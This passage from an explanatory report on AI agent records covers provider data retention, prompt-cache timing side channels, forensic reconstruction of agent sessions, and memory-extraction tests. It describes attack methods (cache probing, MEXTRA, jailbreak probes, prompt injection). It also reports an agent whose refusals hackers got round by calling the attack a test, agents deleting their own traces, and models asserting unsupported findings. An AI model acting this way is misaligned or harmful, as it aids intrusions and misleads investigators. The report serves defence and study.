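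OpenAI chose differently, as Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promised to keep ZDR and previewed Private Safety Processing, in which its automated systems scan related interactions together while the content stays on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert. The customer receives the full alert and may share the content to appeal.

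Anthropic has since taken a similar approach. Its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it planned to roll out in phases from autumn 2026, let customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys, and send the flags to the customers' staff. Until the safeguards are ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with ZDR for internal business applications.

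Under these "zero retention" arrangements, the provider may hold nothing, but the customer's own storage contains a complete record because the safety system needs one. If the manager's company had used such a system, the investigator could read the session without the provider's help, and so could anyone who broke into that storage account.

### Screenshots

Some agents operate a computer by looking at screenshots, which capture whatever is visible, including things unrelated to the task, such as a customer's address in a side panel. Where a screenshot goes depends on who runs the browser.

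When the customer's own software takes the screenshots, the customer holds them. With Anthropic's computer use tool, for example, the developer's program takes the screenshots, stores them in the developer's environment and sends them to the model. Anthropic includes the tool in its zero data retention (ZDR) arrangement.

When the provider runs the agent's browser, it also holds the screenshots. ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI has since withdrawn, browsed on OpenAI's computers. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the screenshots stayed with the conversation until the user deleted it, and OpenAI then took up to 90 days to remove them, compared with up to 30 for an ordinary chat. Authorised staff and contractors could open this content to investigate abuse, answer a support request, handle a legal matter or, unless the user had opted out, improve the models. The software took no screenshots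 while the user had control of the browser to type a password.

Employers saw less of this record than OpenAI did. The compliance feed for business customers included the agent's conversations but not its individual actions, such as clicks and requests to connected apps. If the reporting agent had run there, the manager's company could have read the one-sentence request and the reply, but little of what happened in between.

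The replacement is a cloud browser inside ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* explains that the user types a password into a secure form that the model can't see, and that ChatGPT doesn't store the password. But the browser stays signed in for later tasks until the session expires or the user clears the site's data. OpenAI handles information from the websites under the user's ordinary ChatGPT data settings and gives no separate retention period for screenshots, so the old 90-day figure may no longer apply.

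### Tool vendors and monitoring services

An agent also sends data to the operators of its tools. When a tool is connected through MCP, the server's operator receives the arguments of each call and keeps them under its own policy. OpenAI and Anthropic both exclude such services from their promises, so a ZDR contract with the model's provider doesn't cover a weather service, a ticketing system or a hosted database that the agent queries. Website publishers may also keep the addresses an agent fetches, which can include search terms such as a customer's name.

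When a company uses a coding agent built on someone else's model, its code and prompts may pass through the toolmaker before they reach the model's provider. Cognition, which sells autonomous coding agents, welcomed Anthropic's new safeguards because "customer data and identities never leave our side". That may reassure Cognition's customers about Anthropic, but it also means they have to ask Cognition what data it keeps and for how long.

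Monitoring services also keep copies. Anthropic's API can export traces in the OpenTelemetry format to a destination the customer chooses, where the receiving service's retention and access rules apply. A company's security team may have negotiated ZDR with a model provider while its developers send every prompt to a monitoring product that keeps tool arguments and results by default, as Sentry's does. The theft of Cursor's traces from shared storage shows that these secondary copies can be valuable to attackers.

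The investigator can list every service that received a request or a trace during the session, then check each one's terms. The agent's configuration on the laptop names the connected tools, and the program's settings show whether it exported traces. The terms may have changed since the session, so the investigator needs the version that applied that day.

### When a court overrode deletion

The law can override a provider's promise to delete data, as a copyright case in New York has shown. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 over their use of millions of news articles to build AI systems, and other publishers joined. ChatGPT's logs could show how it used the publishers' articles in its answers, but OpenAI was routinely deleting many of those logs, so the plaintiffs asked the court to stop the deletion.

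By May 2025 a magistrate judge had ordered OpenAI to preserve content that it would normally have deleted. According to OpenAI, the order covered users of ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, including chats they had already deleted, and API customers without a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu. It also did not affect customers using the ZDR interfaces, because OpenAI had none of their content to preserve. OpenAI stored the preserved data in a separate system under legal hold, where a small, audited legal and security team could access it only to meet legal obligations.

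OpenAI appealed, calling the demand sweeping, unnecessary and based on speculation. The publishers argue that a party to a lawsuit shouldn't be allowed to erase evidence just because its privacy policy calls for deletion. Both sides have legitimate interests, and the people whose conversations OpenAI had to keep were not parties to the case.

OpenAI's obligation to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025. In October, OpenAI said it would still hold a limited set of user data from April to September 2025 because the plaintiffs continued to demand it, but that it no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. If the reporting agent had run in June 2025 over an ordinary API account, the order would have covered its requests. Under its published terms, OpenAI would have deleted the password from its logs by the end of July, but the password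 could have stayed in storage long after that because of the order.

On 9 July 2026 the publishers asked the judge to sanction OpenAI, alleging that it "chose obstruction" over releasing datasets and chat logs (O'Brien and Noveck 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). They argue that an OpenAI employee's deposition contradicts the company's earlier statements. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that they accuse OpenAI of deleting conversation logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools for searching them. *Le New York Times accuse OpenAI d'avoir menti*, an article in the French trade press, reports that the alleged deletions covered billions of records that OpenAI had a duty to preserve. Darth Sahara (2026), in *OpenAI оказалась под угрозой жёстких санкций из-за сокрытия улик*, reports a further allegation that OpenAI hid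 samples of tens of millions of conversations and supplied other data in a form nobody could analyse.

These are one side's accusations, and OpenAI had not responded when O'Brien and Noveck wrote. They matter to any customer because they concern whether a provider can search its logs for a particular text. If the publishers are right, OpenAI could do so while saying that it couldn't. Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that, as of 2 November 2026, publishers asserting rights in 10.8 million works were still waiting for a ruling on summary judgment, which would decide all or part of the case without a trial.

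### Why a cached beginning is faster

Prompt caches are the provider's least readable copy, but the only one that can reveal something to another customer without a break-in. Before a model produces its first word, it processes the whole input and computes two lists of numbers for each token, a key and a value, which its attention mechanism uses when processing later tokens. In the models behind today's chatbots and agents, a token's key and value depend only on that token and the ones before it. The numbers for the first 2,000 tokens of a text are therefore the same whatever follows, so a server can store them and load them later instead of computing them again.

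Reusing the cache shortens the time to first token, the delay before the answer begins. In *Governing the KV Cache*, Addagada (2026) measured this delay on an Nvidia A100 processor running Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. The first token took 149.6 milliseconds when the server had not seen the prompt's first 2,119 tokens before, and 32.8 milliseconds when those tokens were already in the cache.

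To find out whether it has seen a beginning before, vLLM divides the text into blocks, by default of 16 tokens, and gives each block a hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents. Each fingerprint also includes the previous one:

h₀ = H(block 0), and hⱼ = H(hⱼ₋₁, block j) for every later block.

If one token changes, the fingerprints of its block and every later block change, so the server can reuse only the blocks before the change. In the basic version of this scheme, the fingerprint doesn't depend on who sent the text. If two customers send the same 2,000 tokens, the second gets a faster response and can tell from the speed that someone sent that text recently.

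Providers keep these entries for different lengths of time. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lists lifetimes of five minutes for Anthropic, five to ten minutes for OpenAI, one hour by default for Google's Gemini and hours to days for DeepSeek. The OpenAI figure is out of date. OpenAI now stores the cached numbers for up to 24 hours, encrypted, on the machines that run the model. Anthropic holds them in memory, together with hashes of the text, and deletes them promptly after they expire. A longer lifetime saves customers money but also gives anyone trying to probe the cache more time.

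### The audit of 17 providers

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested whether commercial providers exposed their customers in this way. In September and October 2024 they examined 17 providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and Microsoft Azure. They designed the audit as a statistical test to avoid mistaking ordinary network delays for a cache.

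They collected two sets of response times. To get a slow response, they sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, which nobody could have sent before. To get a fast one, they sent such a prompt from a "victim" account, then sent a prompt with the same first 95 per cent from an "attacker" account and timed the answer. They did this 250 times for each set. If the provider has no cache that the two accounts share, the two sets come from the same distribution. The researchers compared them with a one-sided Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, whose statistic is

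D = max over t of [F_hit(t) − F_miss(t)],

where F(t) is the share of responses that arrived within time t. Suppose, as an invented example, that 70 per cent of the attempted cache hits arrived within 300 milliseconds but only 5 per cent of the misses did. D would then be at least 0.65, far more than chance would produce with 250 samples. Gu and colleagues reported a cache only if a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in 100 million tests, and they tightened the threshold further when they ran several tests on one API.

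The researchers first used one account for both roles, then two accounts in the same organisation, then two unconnected accounts. They found caching at eight of the 17 providers. At seven of these, unconnected customers shared a cache: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI, this applied to an embedding model. OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku each shared a cache only within an organisation, as both companies had documented. This agreement with the documentation is good evidence that the test works.

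Finding no cache by timing is weaker evidence than finding one. DeepSeek reported cache hits in its API responses, but Gu and colleagues could not detect them by timing. The other providers where they detected no cache may also have had one.

The researchers told the providers in October 2024 and waited at least 60 days before publishing. At least five made changes, including ending the sharing between organisations and updating their documentation, and OpenAI fixed its embedding model. The audit describes the industry as it was two years ago, so its list of seven doesn't show which providers leak now. The test is cheap enough to repeat, since a single run cost between $1.69 and $8.44 in the most expensive setting.

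### How realistic the attack is

Gu and colleagues showed that an attacker could confirm a guess thousands of tokens long. They also tried to extract an unknown prompt piece by piece, but failed because they could not reliably detect one additional cached token. A single wrong guess ends the attack, because the cache only matches text that is identical from the start of the prompt. An attacker also can't repeat a measurement to reduce the noise, because the first attempt puts the attacker's own guess in the cache.

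Laboratory attacks have done much better. In the published results collected by Chu and colleagues, an attack called PromptPeek recovered 95 to 99 per cent of its targets, depending on how much the attacker knew beforehand, with 148 to 306 requests per token. EarlyBird succeeded 89 per cent of the time with about 113 requests per token. Gu and colleagues point out that the EarlyBird researchers ran their extraction without network delay, knew the distribution of likely prompts and explicitly cleared the cache between measurements. An outsider probing a commercial service has none of these advantages.

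Matching in blocks also makes extraction harder. If a cache matches 16 tokens at a time, an attacker has to get all 16 right before seeing any signal. With a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, Addagada calculates about 10⁸³ possibilities. But many business prompts are templates with one blank. If the attacker knows a bank's template and wants an eight-digit account number, there are only 10⁸ candidates, or between 10⁴ and 10⁶ if the first digits are known. Checking whether a particular account number is in the cache takes one request, whatever the block size. An attacker with a list of clients could learn which of them a service had handled that day without recovering any of their conversations.

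The single request works only if the attacker can detect the difference that one more matching block makes, which is hard over a noisy network. Detecting it is easier if a long, known passage follows the blank, because a correct guess then makes the whole passage match too.

The attack looks unpromising against the reporting agent. The password comes after the standing instructions, the tool descriptions, the name of the folder, the manager's sentence and the first lines of the settings file, and an outsider would have to reproduce all of that exactly before a guess at the password could produce a cache hit. The outsider would also need to share a cache with the manager's company, which the audit did not find possible with OpenAI's or Anthropic's chat models. A colleague in the same organisation does share a cache and may know most of the text, but could more easily open the monitoring dashboard.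 The realistic targets are services that put a short private value into a fixed template and share one cache among many customers, such as a company that runs its own vLLM server for several clients.

### Defences and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to give each customer a separate cache. Addagada does it by adding a secret value, derived from the customer's identity, to the first fingerprint:

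h₀ = H(σ_customer, block 0).

Because each fingerprint depends on the one before, this change makes every later block specific to the customer, so a stranger's guess can't match even if the guessed text is correct. vLLM already has a setting for such a value. The method doesn't protect semantic caches, which return a stored answer when a new question is similar to an old one, so those need a separate index for each customer.

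Separating caches slows responses by an amount that depends on the workload. Where customers' prompts overlapped to a realistic degree, Chu and colleagues found that it delayed the first token by 2.3 to 8.9 per cent on Llama-2-13B and by 8.3 to 38.9 per cent on the larger Llama-2-70B. In a collection of multi-turn conversations, they found that the reuse rate for cached material was 31 per cent within a single user's requests and 9 per cent between users. In a collection of task prompts, it was zero within a single user's requests and 63 per cent between users. An agent's loop resembles the multi-turn conversations, since each request repeats the previous one, so separate caches should slow agents relatively little. The main loss is that customers of the same product can't share the cached copy of the standing instructions they all send.

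Addagada proposes to recover that loss by sharing the common beginning and adding the secret value only at the first block where customers' texts differ. An attacker learns nothing from a match on instructions that everyone sends. With 2,000 shared tokens followed by 119 private ones, the estimated delay is 41.2 milliseconds, and the defence keeps 92.8 per cent of the benefit of full sharing, compared with 62.6 per cent with 1,500 shared tokens. Addagada extrapolated these figures from the timings above and tested the defence itself only in simulation.

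Other systems let software decide what is private. SafeKV, by Chu and colleagues, treats every new cache entry as private and shares it only after a check. Pattern rules look for text such as email addresses, a small model screens the rest, and a large model examines the doubtful cases. A monitor makes an entry private again if its use starts to look like probing. Compared with full separation, SafeKV cut the added delay before the first token by up to 40.58 per cent and handled up to 2.66 times as many requests.

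*CachePrune* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) works with single tokens instead of blocks. In one set of search prompts, the user's own words made up 8.8 per cent of the text, and a standard detector marked only 0.2 per cent of the text as sensitive. CachePrune leaves out the marked tokens and shares the rest, wherever it occurs in a prompt. The first token arrived up to 4.5 times sooner than without sharing. An attacker who pieced together the shared parts and guessed the gaps recovered 2.2 per cent of the sensitive items exactly and the meaning of 6.4 per cent.

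Reusing cached fragments wherever they occur weakens the protection of the reporting agent's password. When a cache matches only from the beginning, the large amount of unknown text before the password helps protect it. Without that protection, the system depends on its detector to mark the password as sensitive. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a sensitive token the detector misses can leak directly, and a made-up database password is easy to miss because it follows no known pattern.

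## Reconstructing what an agent did from its records

Suppose a backup of the sales manager's laptop contains the transcript of the weekly report repair, and the company wants to know whether the agent gave the database password to anyone. An investigator has to work through a long file of messages, commands and outputs to establish what the agent did, in what order and who prompted it, and cite the record that supports each statement. Investigators have to do the same work when an agent has deleted the wrong files or paid the wrong person while nobody was watching.

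### From a transcript to an account of events

The investigator starts by putting the events in order. Each line in an OpenClaw transcript has its own identifier and that of a parent line, so if somebody removes a line, a later one may point to a record that no longer exists. Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw also divides a session into runs, one for each interaction with the user, and that its runtime logs mark the stages of each run. The transcript also records each compaction, after which the model may no longer receive an instruction the user gave earlier.

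The next step is to pair each tool call with its result, using the identifier they share. A call shows only what the agent tried to do. The result contains the output and an error flag. If the reporting agent had sent the database a command to delete rows and the transcript contained no result, the laptop might have crashed before or just after the command arrived, and the transcript alone would not show which.

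The investigator then traces each action to its trigger, which could be a message from the user, a note in long-term memory, a scheduled job or text from outside. Gruber and Hilgert suggest sorting actions into those the user directly requested, those the agent inferred from an ambiguous request, those it started itself and those whose origin nobody can determine. The manager made only a vague request to fix the report, and the agent inferred that it should open the settings file. OpenClaw keeps a history of each scheduled job's runs, which helps an investigator find actions that no request preceded. Some of these jobs run in their own sessions, so an investigator who reads only the main transcript can miss them.

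Text from outside needs particular attention because of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page, email or file that the agent reads. If the reporting agent had emailed the fifty customer rows to an unfamiliar address, the investigator could search the earlier records for that address. If it appeared in a web page the agent had just read, and nowhere in the manager's messages, the page would be the likely origin. This would show that the model had access to the address there, but would not prove that the page caused the email.

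Comparing the transcript with records that other machines made can expose gaps in either. The company's database server logs its own connections. If the server received a query under the agent's login that isn't in the transcript, somebody may have edited the transcript, or another program may have used the same login. The server's log also records the stranger's connection, with a time and a network address.

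Finally, the investigator writes down what the records can't establish. In the manager's session, a search finds the password only in the output of the settings file and the arguments of the database query. The investigator can report that the transcript shows the agent passing the password to no tool except the database tool. But the agent also sent it to the model's provider with every later request, and the transcript doesn't show who has opened the file since, so the laptop remains a possible source of the leak.

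### When a citation cannot be checked

A company with thousands of transcripts will want a language model to do some of this reading. In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether models make only claims the records support.

The study used saved sessions from an earlier experiment on prompt injection in AgentDojo, a test environment that includes a simulated bank with 11 tools. The agents ran on GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Before each tool call, the agent had to write a short explanation and list the inputs it relied on, using labels such as "in-3". The researchers selected 96 sessions regardless of whether an attack had succeeded. Of these, 64 contained a suitable action, and they covered 13 banking tasks. A fixed rule picked one action per session and one value the agent had submitted, such as the account number of the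 person it was paying.

They then asked three questions about each value:

1. Does it appear in the user's own request?
2. Which earlier records contain it?
3. Which of those records did the agent cite?

The answer to question 2 is a set of record addresses:

H(s, a) = {ℓ(e) : e is an outside record available before action a, and s occurs in e},

where s is the value and ℓ(e) is the address of record e within the session. The answer to question 3 keeps only the addresses that the agent also cited:

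J(s, a) = H(s, a) ∩ {m(b) : b is a label the agent listed for action a}.

Here m is a small table that links each label to a record's address. In one case the agent read a bill, sent money to the account number in it and listed "in-3" as the basis for the payment. Anyone can see that the number appears in the bill, but to know that "in-3" meant the bill, a reader needs a line in the table linking "in-3" to the result of the first action.

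Two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, read each case with the table and without it. They could reply that the evidence was insufficient. In 28 of the 64 cases, question 3 could not be answered without the table, so that was the only justified reply when the table was missing. In the other 36, the agent had cited nothing or no earlier record contained the value. The models answered the 28 cases as follows.

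| Reader | Table linking labels to records | Rightly declined to answer | Supported answer | Unsupported assertion | Unsupported, but matched the full record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | Missing | 7 | 0 | 21 | 12 |
| Luna | Present | 0 | 21 | 5 | 0 |
| Sonnet | Missing | 2 | 0 | 26 | 22 |
| Sonnet | Present | 0 | 24 | 4 | 0 |

Without the table, Sonnet made unsupported assertions in 26 of the 28 cases, and 22 of them happened to match the full record. It also answered question 2 correctly in all 64 cases, so someone spot-checking those answers would have had no reason to be suspicious.

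The 22 correct guesses are not evidence, because only the researchers, who held the full record, could tell them from the four wrong ones. An investigator who accepted all 26 would report four false findings with the same confidence as the rest. If a bank customer then disputed a payment, the investigator could not show why "in-3" was the bill and not some other document. Sonnet gave the same answer in the bill case with and without the table, but the answer was a finding only with the table, which let anyone check it.

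Asking another model for a second opinion does not solve this. In 11 cases without the table, Luna and Sonnet gave the same unsupported answer, which matched the full record, so their agreement would have looked like confirmation. An organisation also cannot detect the problem by scoring the models only on whether they are right. Across all 64 cases, adding the table raised Sonnet's matches with the full record only from 46 to 49, but its justified answers rose from 26 to 49. Luna's matches rose from 43 to 49 and its justified answers from 38 to 49. When Yun and colleagues weighted the 13 tasks equally, justified answers rose by about 32 percentage points for Sonnet and 14 for Luna, with Luna's interval running from almost zero to 30.

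A label such as "in-3" might lead a model to guess, since it seems to refer to the third input. When the researchers replaced the labels with random strings, Luna's unsupported assertions in the 28 cases fell from 21 to 14, while Sonnet's stayed at 26. Each model answered only once per condition, so some of Luna's improvement may be due to chance.

In a companion experiment, Luna and Sonnet both declined to answer question 3 in all 64 cases when they had only the tool log. This was correct because the log does not show what the agent cited. After the researchers added the agent's explanation and its list of labels, Luna made 27 unsupported assertions and Sonnet made 28. The extra text didn't help either model find the records that contained the value, and on that question Luna's score fell from 60 to 55 and Sonnet's from 64 to 63.

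A simple program that searched for exact matches and looked up labels gave the justified answer to every question, with or without the table. Even with the table, the models made 12 to 16 errors on question 3 across the 64 cases. For questions like these, an investigator should use the program, and could use a model to suggest which values to trace.

The study covers one simulated bank, and no human investigators took part. The researchers removed the table themselves, so their figures do not show how often real systems fail to keep one. Following the recommendation to keep the table would add almost no sensitive data, because it holds labels and addresses but none of the text they refer to. The harness has to save the table during the session, because nobody can recover a link that the software never recorded. Yun and colleagues also advise keeping the tool calls and results in order, preserving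 the user's genuine request and the channel it came through, and marking the agent's explanations as generated text. If a company exports a shortened version of the session, it should state which fields it left out. Redaction can break the same links, since an investigator can't search for a value that the software has removed.

### The Aur0ra sessions

In 2026, transcripts gave outsiders an unusually close view of a criminal group at work. Gambit Security, a company in Tel Aviv, found a server that Aur0ra, a new extortion group, had accidentally left open to the internet. The server contained 28 chat sessions in which one or more of the group's hackers directed Cursor's agent. Gambit published *Aurora ransomware targets ESXi, abuses Cursor Agent for exploitation* on 27 August (ESXi is software for running virtual machines). OODA Loop's *Ransomware operator ran Cursor Agent inside ten victim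 networks* names Eyal Sela, Gambit's director of threat intelligence, as the author of Gambit's report.

The sessions showed how the hackers divided the work between themselves and the agent. They first obtained stolen credentials or another way into each network, then asked the agent to scan it, list what an account could do and try to gain further access. They sometimes specified a tool and sometimes gave only a goal. *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations* (Coker, 2026) quotes Gambit's finding that most commands failed at the first attempt. The agent revised them, and some eventually worked, while others produced only a report of the failures. It also refused some requests, but the hackers almost always got round the refusals by claiming the attack was a test. *Hackers Used AI Assistant Cursor for Attacks on Corporate Networks*, an article on the trade site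 it-daily, adds that the hackers forbade certain risky actions, such as locking users out of their accounts.

A victim's own logs could have recorded many of the commands, but not the refusals, the false claim about a test or the limits the hackers set, because those existed only in the conversation.

Even so, the sessions left basic questions unanswered. Coker reports ten victims and activity until 26 May. Raphael Satter of Reuters (2026), in *Russian-Speaking Cybercriminals Used SpaceX's Cursor AI Tool to Hack 7 Companies*, reports at least seven companies breached and chat logs that end on 21 May. The numbers may differ because some of the companies attacked were not breached, but neither account explains why the dates differ. Gambit cautions that nobody can be certain how much Cursor contributed to each breach. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1661* notes that independent reporting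 could not establish whether every breach led to data theft or extortion.

Sela estimated that Cursor made the attacks 30 to 50 per cent faster. This figure is an expert's judgement, because session records can show how long the agent took but not how long the same hackers would have needed without it. *Caught in 4K*, a report by a second security company, CloudSEK, lists the operator's shell history among the files in an exposed directory from the group. An investigator could compare the commands in that history with those in the agent's sessions to help separate the hackers' work from the agent's.

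The records also exposed the victims. Neither Gambit nor CloudSEK named them, but parts of the chat data were still online in August, and Satter used that data to identify six companies. Anyone else who found the server could have done the same.

The companies whose products the hackers used may have had fewer records by then. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the requests went to Anthropic's model through Cursor. Under its usual API terms, Anthropic would have deleted its copies of the May requests by July unless a safety system had flagged them. Cursor and its parent company, SpaceX, did not reply to Satter's questions.

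### Checking what an agent claims to have done

Agents also report their own successes, and these reports can be wrong. *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026) describes a second case in which Gambit had to decide how far to trust such reports. In September 2026, Gambit recovered a server from which an attacker was running three open-source agent programs against hundreds of online retailers.

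Gambit looked for stolen data on the server, checked retailers' websites and public scanning records for card-stealing scripts, and read the agents' logs and claims. The claims it could check against the data or the scripts proved accurate. It therefore accepted some claims it could not check, provided that the logs also showed something concrete, such as a server's reply that a command had succeeded. On this basis it counted at least 27 compromised companies between 10 and 15 September. The rule is reasonable, but the claims Gambit could confirm were probably those where the agents had achieved the most, and a claim about a half-finished break-in may be less reliable. Sela acknowledges that the report may contain a few errors.

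The logs also provide a rough measure of autonomy. In one of the three programs, the attacker typed 1,951 prompts across 260 sessions, about 7.5 per session, and most were short instructions about what to do next. The records also helped Gambit trace an agent's failure, the loss of one victim's data, to the agent's own cleanup routine.

Between 10 and 15 September, the attacker launched 105 projects in the program that carried out the break-ins. Gambit could analyse only 48, because somebody had deleted the other 57. The figure of 27 companies is therefore a minimum, and the deleted projects may differ from the surviving ones. If the attacker deleted projects after they succeeded, for example, the remaining files would make the agents look less effective than they were.

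The security company Trend Micro similarly learned about a campaign against Latin American governments and companies from an attacker's conversations with an agent on a badly secured server. All three investigations depended on an attacker's carelessness. Researchers don't find such transcripts from groups that protect their servers, so published accounts of how criminals use agents probably describe the less careful criminals.

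### Reasoning text and repeated runs

An agent's reasoning text can give an investigator leads, but it may not explain why the agent acted. Gruber and Hilgert note that full reasoning text has helped examiners interpret and check a model's output, but warn that the summaries several providers now return may not be faithful to the underlying reasoning. They cite tests by model providers and independent researchers in which reasoning models often failed to mention cues that had shaped their answers. If the reporting agent's reasoning mentions a renamed column, that is a good lead, which the investigator can confirm from the query output. But a hidden instruction in a web page may still have influenced the agent even if the reasoning doesn't mention it, so the account has to be based on the tool calls and outputs. Yun and colleagues are similarly cautious about the agent's citations, since a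 citation records what the agent stated and does not establish why it acted.

Another idea is to run the agent again and see whether it repeats the action. Gruber and Hilgert identify three reasons why it may not:

- The model chooses its words partly at random, so the same input can lead to different tool calls.
- The harness assembles the context window from memory files and working files, which may have changed.
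- Outside services may return different answers the second time.

This problem arose in an earlier experiment by the banking study's researchers, which tested whether removing a suspicious record would have prevented a harmful action. Only one case qualified, and the researchers ran it twice with the record and twice without it. The harmful action did not recur in any of the four runs, so they learned nothing about the record's effect.

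More runs would help. If an agent made the harmful payment in 30 of 100 runs with the record and in none of 100 without it, the record would clearly matter, although this would not prove what happened originally. To repeat a session at all, the investigator needs the original tool outputs to feed back to the model, the model's name, and the list of tools it had. OpenClaw's logs sometimes include the tool list but don't link it to a session. The list usually appears just after a run starts, so an investigator who reaches the logs in time can match the two by their timestamps.

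If the record of the model's name is missing or doubtful, the text of a conversation may help identify the model. White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, trained a classifier that identified which of six models had produced a conversation with 98 per cent accuracy, from a few turns. That figure assumes that the true model is among the candidates. A second method judges whether two conversations came from the same agent, meaning the same model with the same standing instructions. Given one pair of conversations from the same agent and one from different agents, it scored the same-agent pair higher about 77 per cent of the time. With 50 conversations per agent, this rose to 94 per cent. The tests used ordinary chat, so the results may not carry over to coding sessions, where most of the text is tool output.

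### Records the agent can rewrite

All of this assumes that nobody has changed the transcript. An agent that can run commands under the user's account can usually edit or delete its own records. It might do so by following instructions from an intruder or in hidden text, or as a side effect of tidying up. In the retail campaign, the attacker told an agent to delete files it had uploaded and to clear its traces from a victim's system.

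Comparing the transcript with the runtime log will catch a clumsy edit, but both files are on the same machine, so a program that can change one can probably change the other.

Tamper-evident logging makes edits easier to detect. It can chain fingerprints of log records the way vLLM's prompt cache chains fingerprints of text blocks, so if someone later alters the tenth record, its fingerprint and all the later ones no longer match. An intruder who controls the machine could recompute the whole chain, so the software must also regularly send the latest fingerprint to a system that the agent's account cannot change. An investigator can then recompute the chain from the transcript and compare it with the fingerprints stored on that system.

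If the manager's company sends only fingerprints, the separate system can show that somebody edited the transcript without receiving the password or the customer rows. It can't restore a deleted transcript, though. For that, the company needs a full copy elsewhere, which carries its own risks. Some companies may decide to keep full copies only for agents that can move money or delete data, and fingerprints for the rest.

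Fingerprints show whether a record has changed since the software wrote it, but not whether it was accurate or complete at that moment. Yun and colleagues likewise note that investigators have to establish separately where a record came from and who has handled it since. If an intruder had already modified the harness on the manager's laptop, the harness could have left out a tool call and computed a valid chain over the rest. The database server's own log would be the best chance of noticing the missing query.

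## Testing whether outsiders can draw memories out of a running agent

To read a transcript, the stranger in the company's database would have needed to open a file on the manager's laptop, at a provider or on a badly secured server. An agent with long-term memory can also reveal information by repeating what it has stored. If the reporting agent had saved the database password as a memory, somebody who could only send it messages, or put text where it would read it, might have obtained the password. Researchers test for this by storing made-up secrets in an agent's memory and then trying to get them out.

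### How a memory reaches the model

Long-term memory is often too large to send to the model with every request, so the harness selects a few entries. It converts the current input into an embedding, compares it with the embedding of each stored text, and copies the closest texts into the context window. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Isolated but Exposed*, write the selection roughly as

M(x) = the k stored records whose embeddings lie closest to the embedding of x,

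where x is the input and k is a small number, between 2 and 6 in their tests.

Suppose the reporting agent has three notes: that the manager wants totals in euros, that the agent used the reporting login to fix the weekly report, and that the manager is away in August. If the manager asks for the revenue summary, the notes might score 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2 for similarity to the request. With k set to 2, the model receives the first two notes, including the one about the login.

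In the systems that Gao and colleagues studied, the input is the user's request at the first step of the agent loop and the last tool's output at each later step. The harness searches the memory with each input. If a weather service returned a paragraph about database logins instead of a forecast, the harness would retrieve the login note. Anyone who influences the request or the tool output therefore influences which memories the model sees.

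Some products also supply memories without a search. Paul (2026), in *The Memory Heist*, says the memory of Claude's chat assistant has two parts. One is a summary of recent conversations that Anthropic's software rewrites daily and inserts into every new conversation. The other is a tool the model can call to search the full conversation history. An attacker who wants information from the summary does not have to steer a search, because the model already has the text.

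### Planting secrets and asking for them

*Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) shows how to build an extraction test. The tester puts a canary into an earlier session, lets the agent store it, and then questions the agent as an outsider who cannot open the memory store. There are three levels of question. A direct probe asks for the secret, an indirect probe asks what the agent remembers about the user, and a jailbreak probe imitates a developer's debugging instructions. The extraction rate at each level is

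AER = (number of canaries that appear word for word in the answers) ÷ (number of canaries planted).

If a tester planted 50 canaries and recovered 4 with direct probes and 9 with jailbreak probes, the recovery rates would be 8 and 18 per cent.

The same test also measures how often the agent correctly answers questions that depend on remembered facts, because an agent that remembered nothing would get a perfect privacy score without being useful. An answer counts as correct if its embedding has a similarity above 0.50 to that of the expected answer. This standard is rather generous, so the usefulness scores may be somewhat high.

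### When several users share a memory

Some agents keep one memory store for all users, and anyone with an account can search it by asking a question. MEXTRA, an extraction method published in 2025, is designed for an attacker with this kind of access, who can send the agent messages but cannot see inside it. According to Gao and colleagues, each message combines a phrase meant to retrieve records on some topic with a command to repeat what the search returned. A language model writes many varied phrases in advance. Because the agent's answers aren't used to choose the next phrase, many messages return records the attacker already has.

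Gao and colleagues adapted MEXTRA to their own experiment, using a memory of 200 records to match earlier work of this kind. MEXTRA recovered 3.0 per cent of a set of medical records and 7.0 per cent of a set of personal conversations. The method could probably recover more from a shared store, because it was not designed for the private memory and hostile tool in this experiment.

Other methods use the agent's answers to shape their next questions. RAG-Thief writes continuations of the passages it has already recovered, and in the same experiment it obtained 30.0 per cent of the medical records. *ADAM* estimates what the memory probably contains from the agent's replies and adapts its questions accordingly, with a reported success rate of up to 100 per cent. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) points out that this rate counts attempts that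 recover at least one new record. An attacker who got one new record from each of 20 questions would score 100 per cent, even if the store held 10,000 records. The survey also describes MRM-MIA, which tests whether a known text is in an agent's memory. Confirming this can be harmful by itself, for example if the text is a diagnosis and the attacker wants to know whose memory contains it.

Shared memories can also leak without an attack. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives the example of a research group whose agent saves one member's preferred crystallography methods in a common playbook. When a colleague asks what the group is doing, the agent may summarise the playbook and reveal unpublished work.

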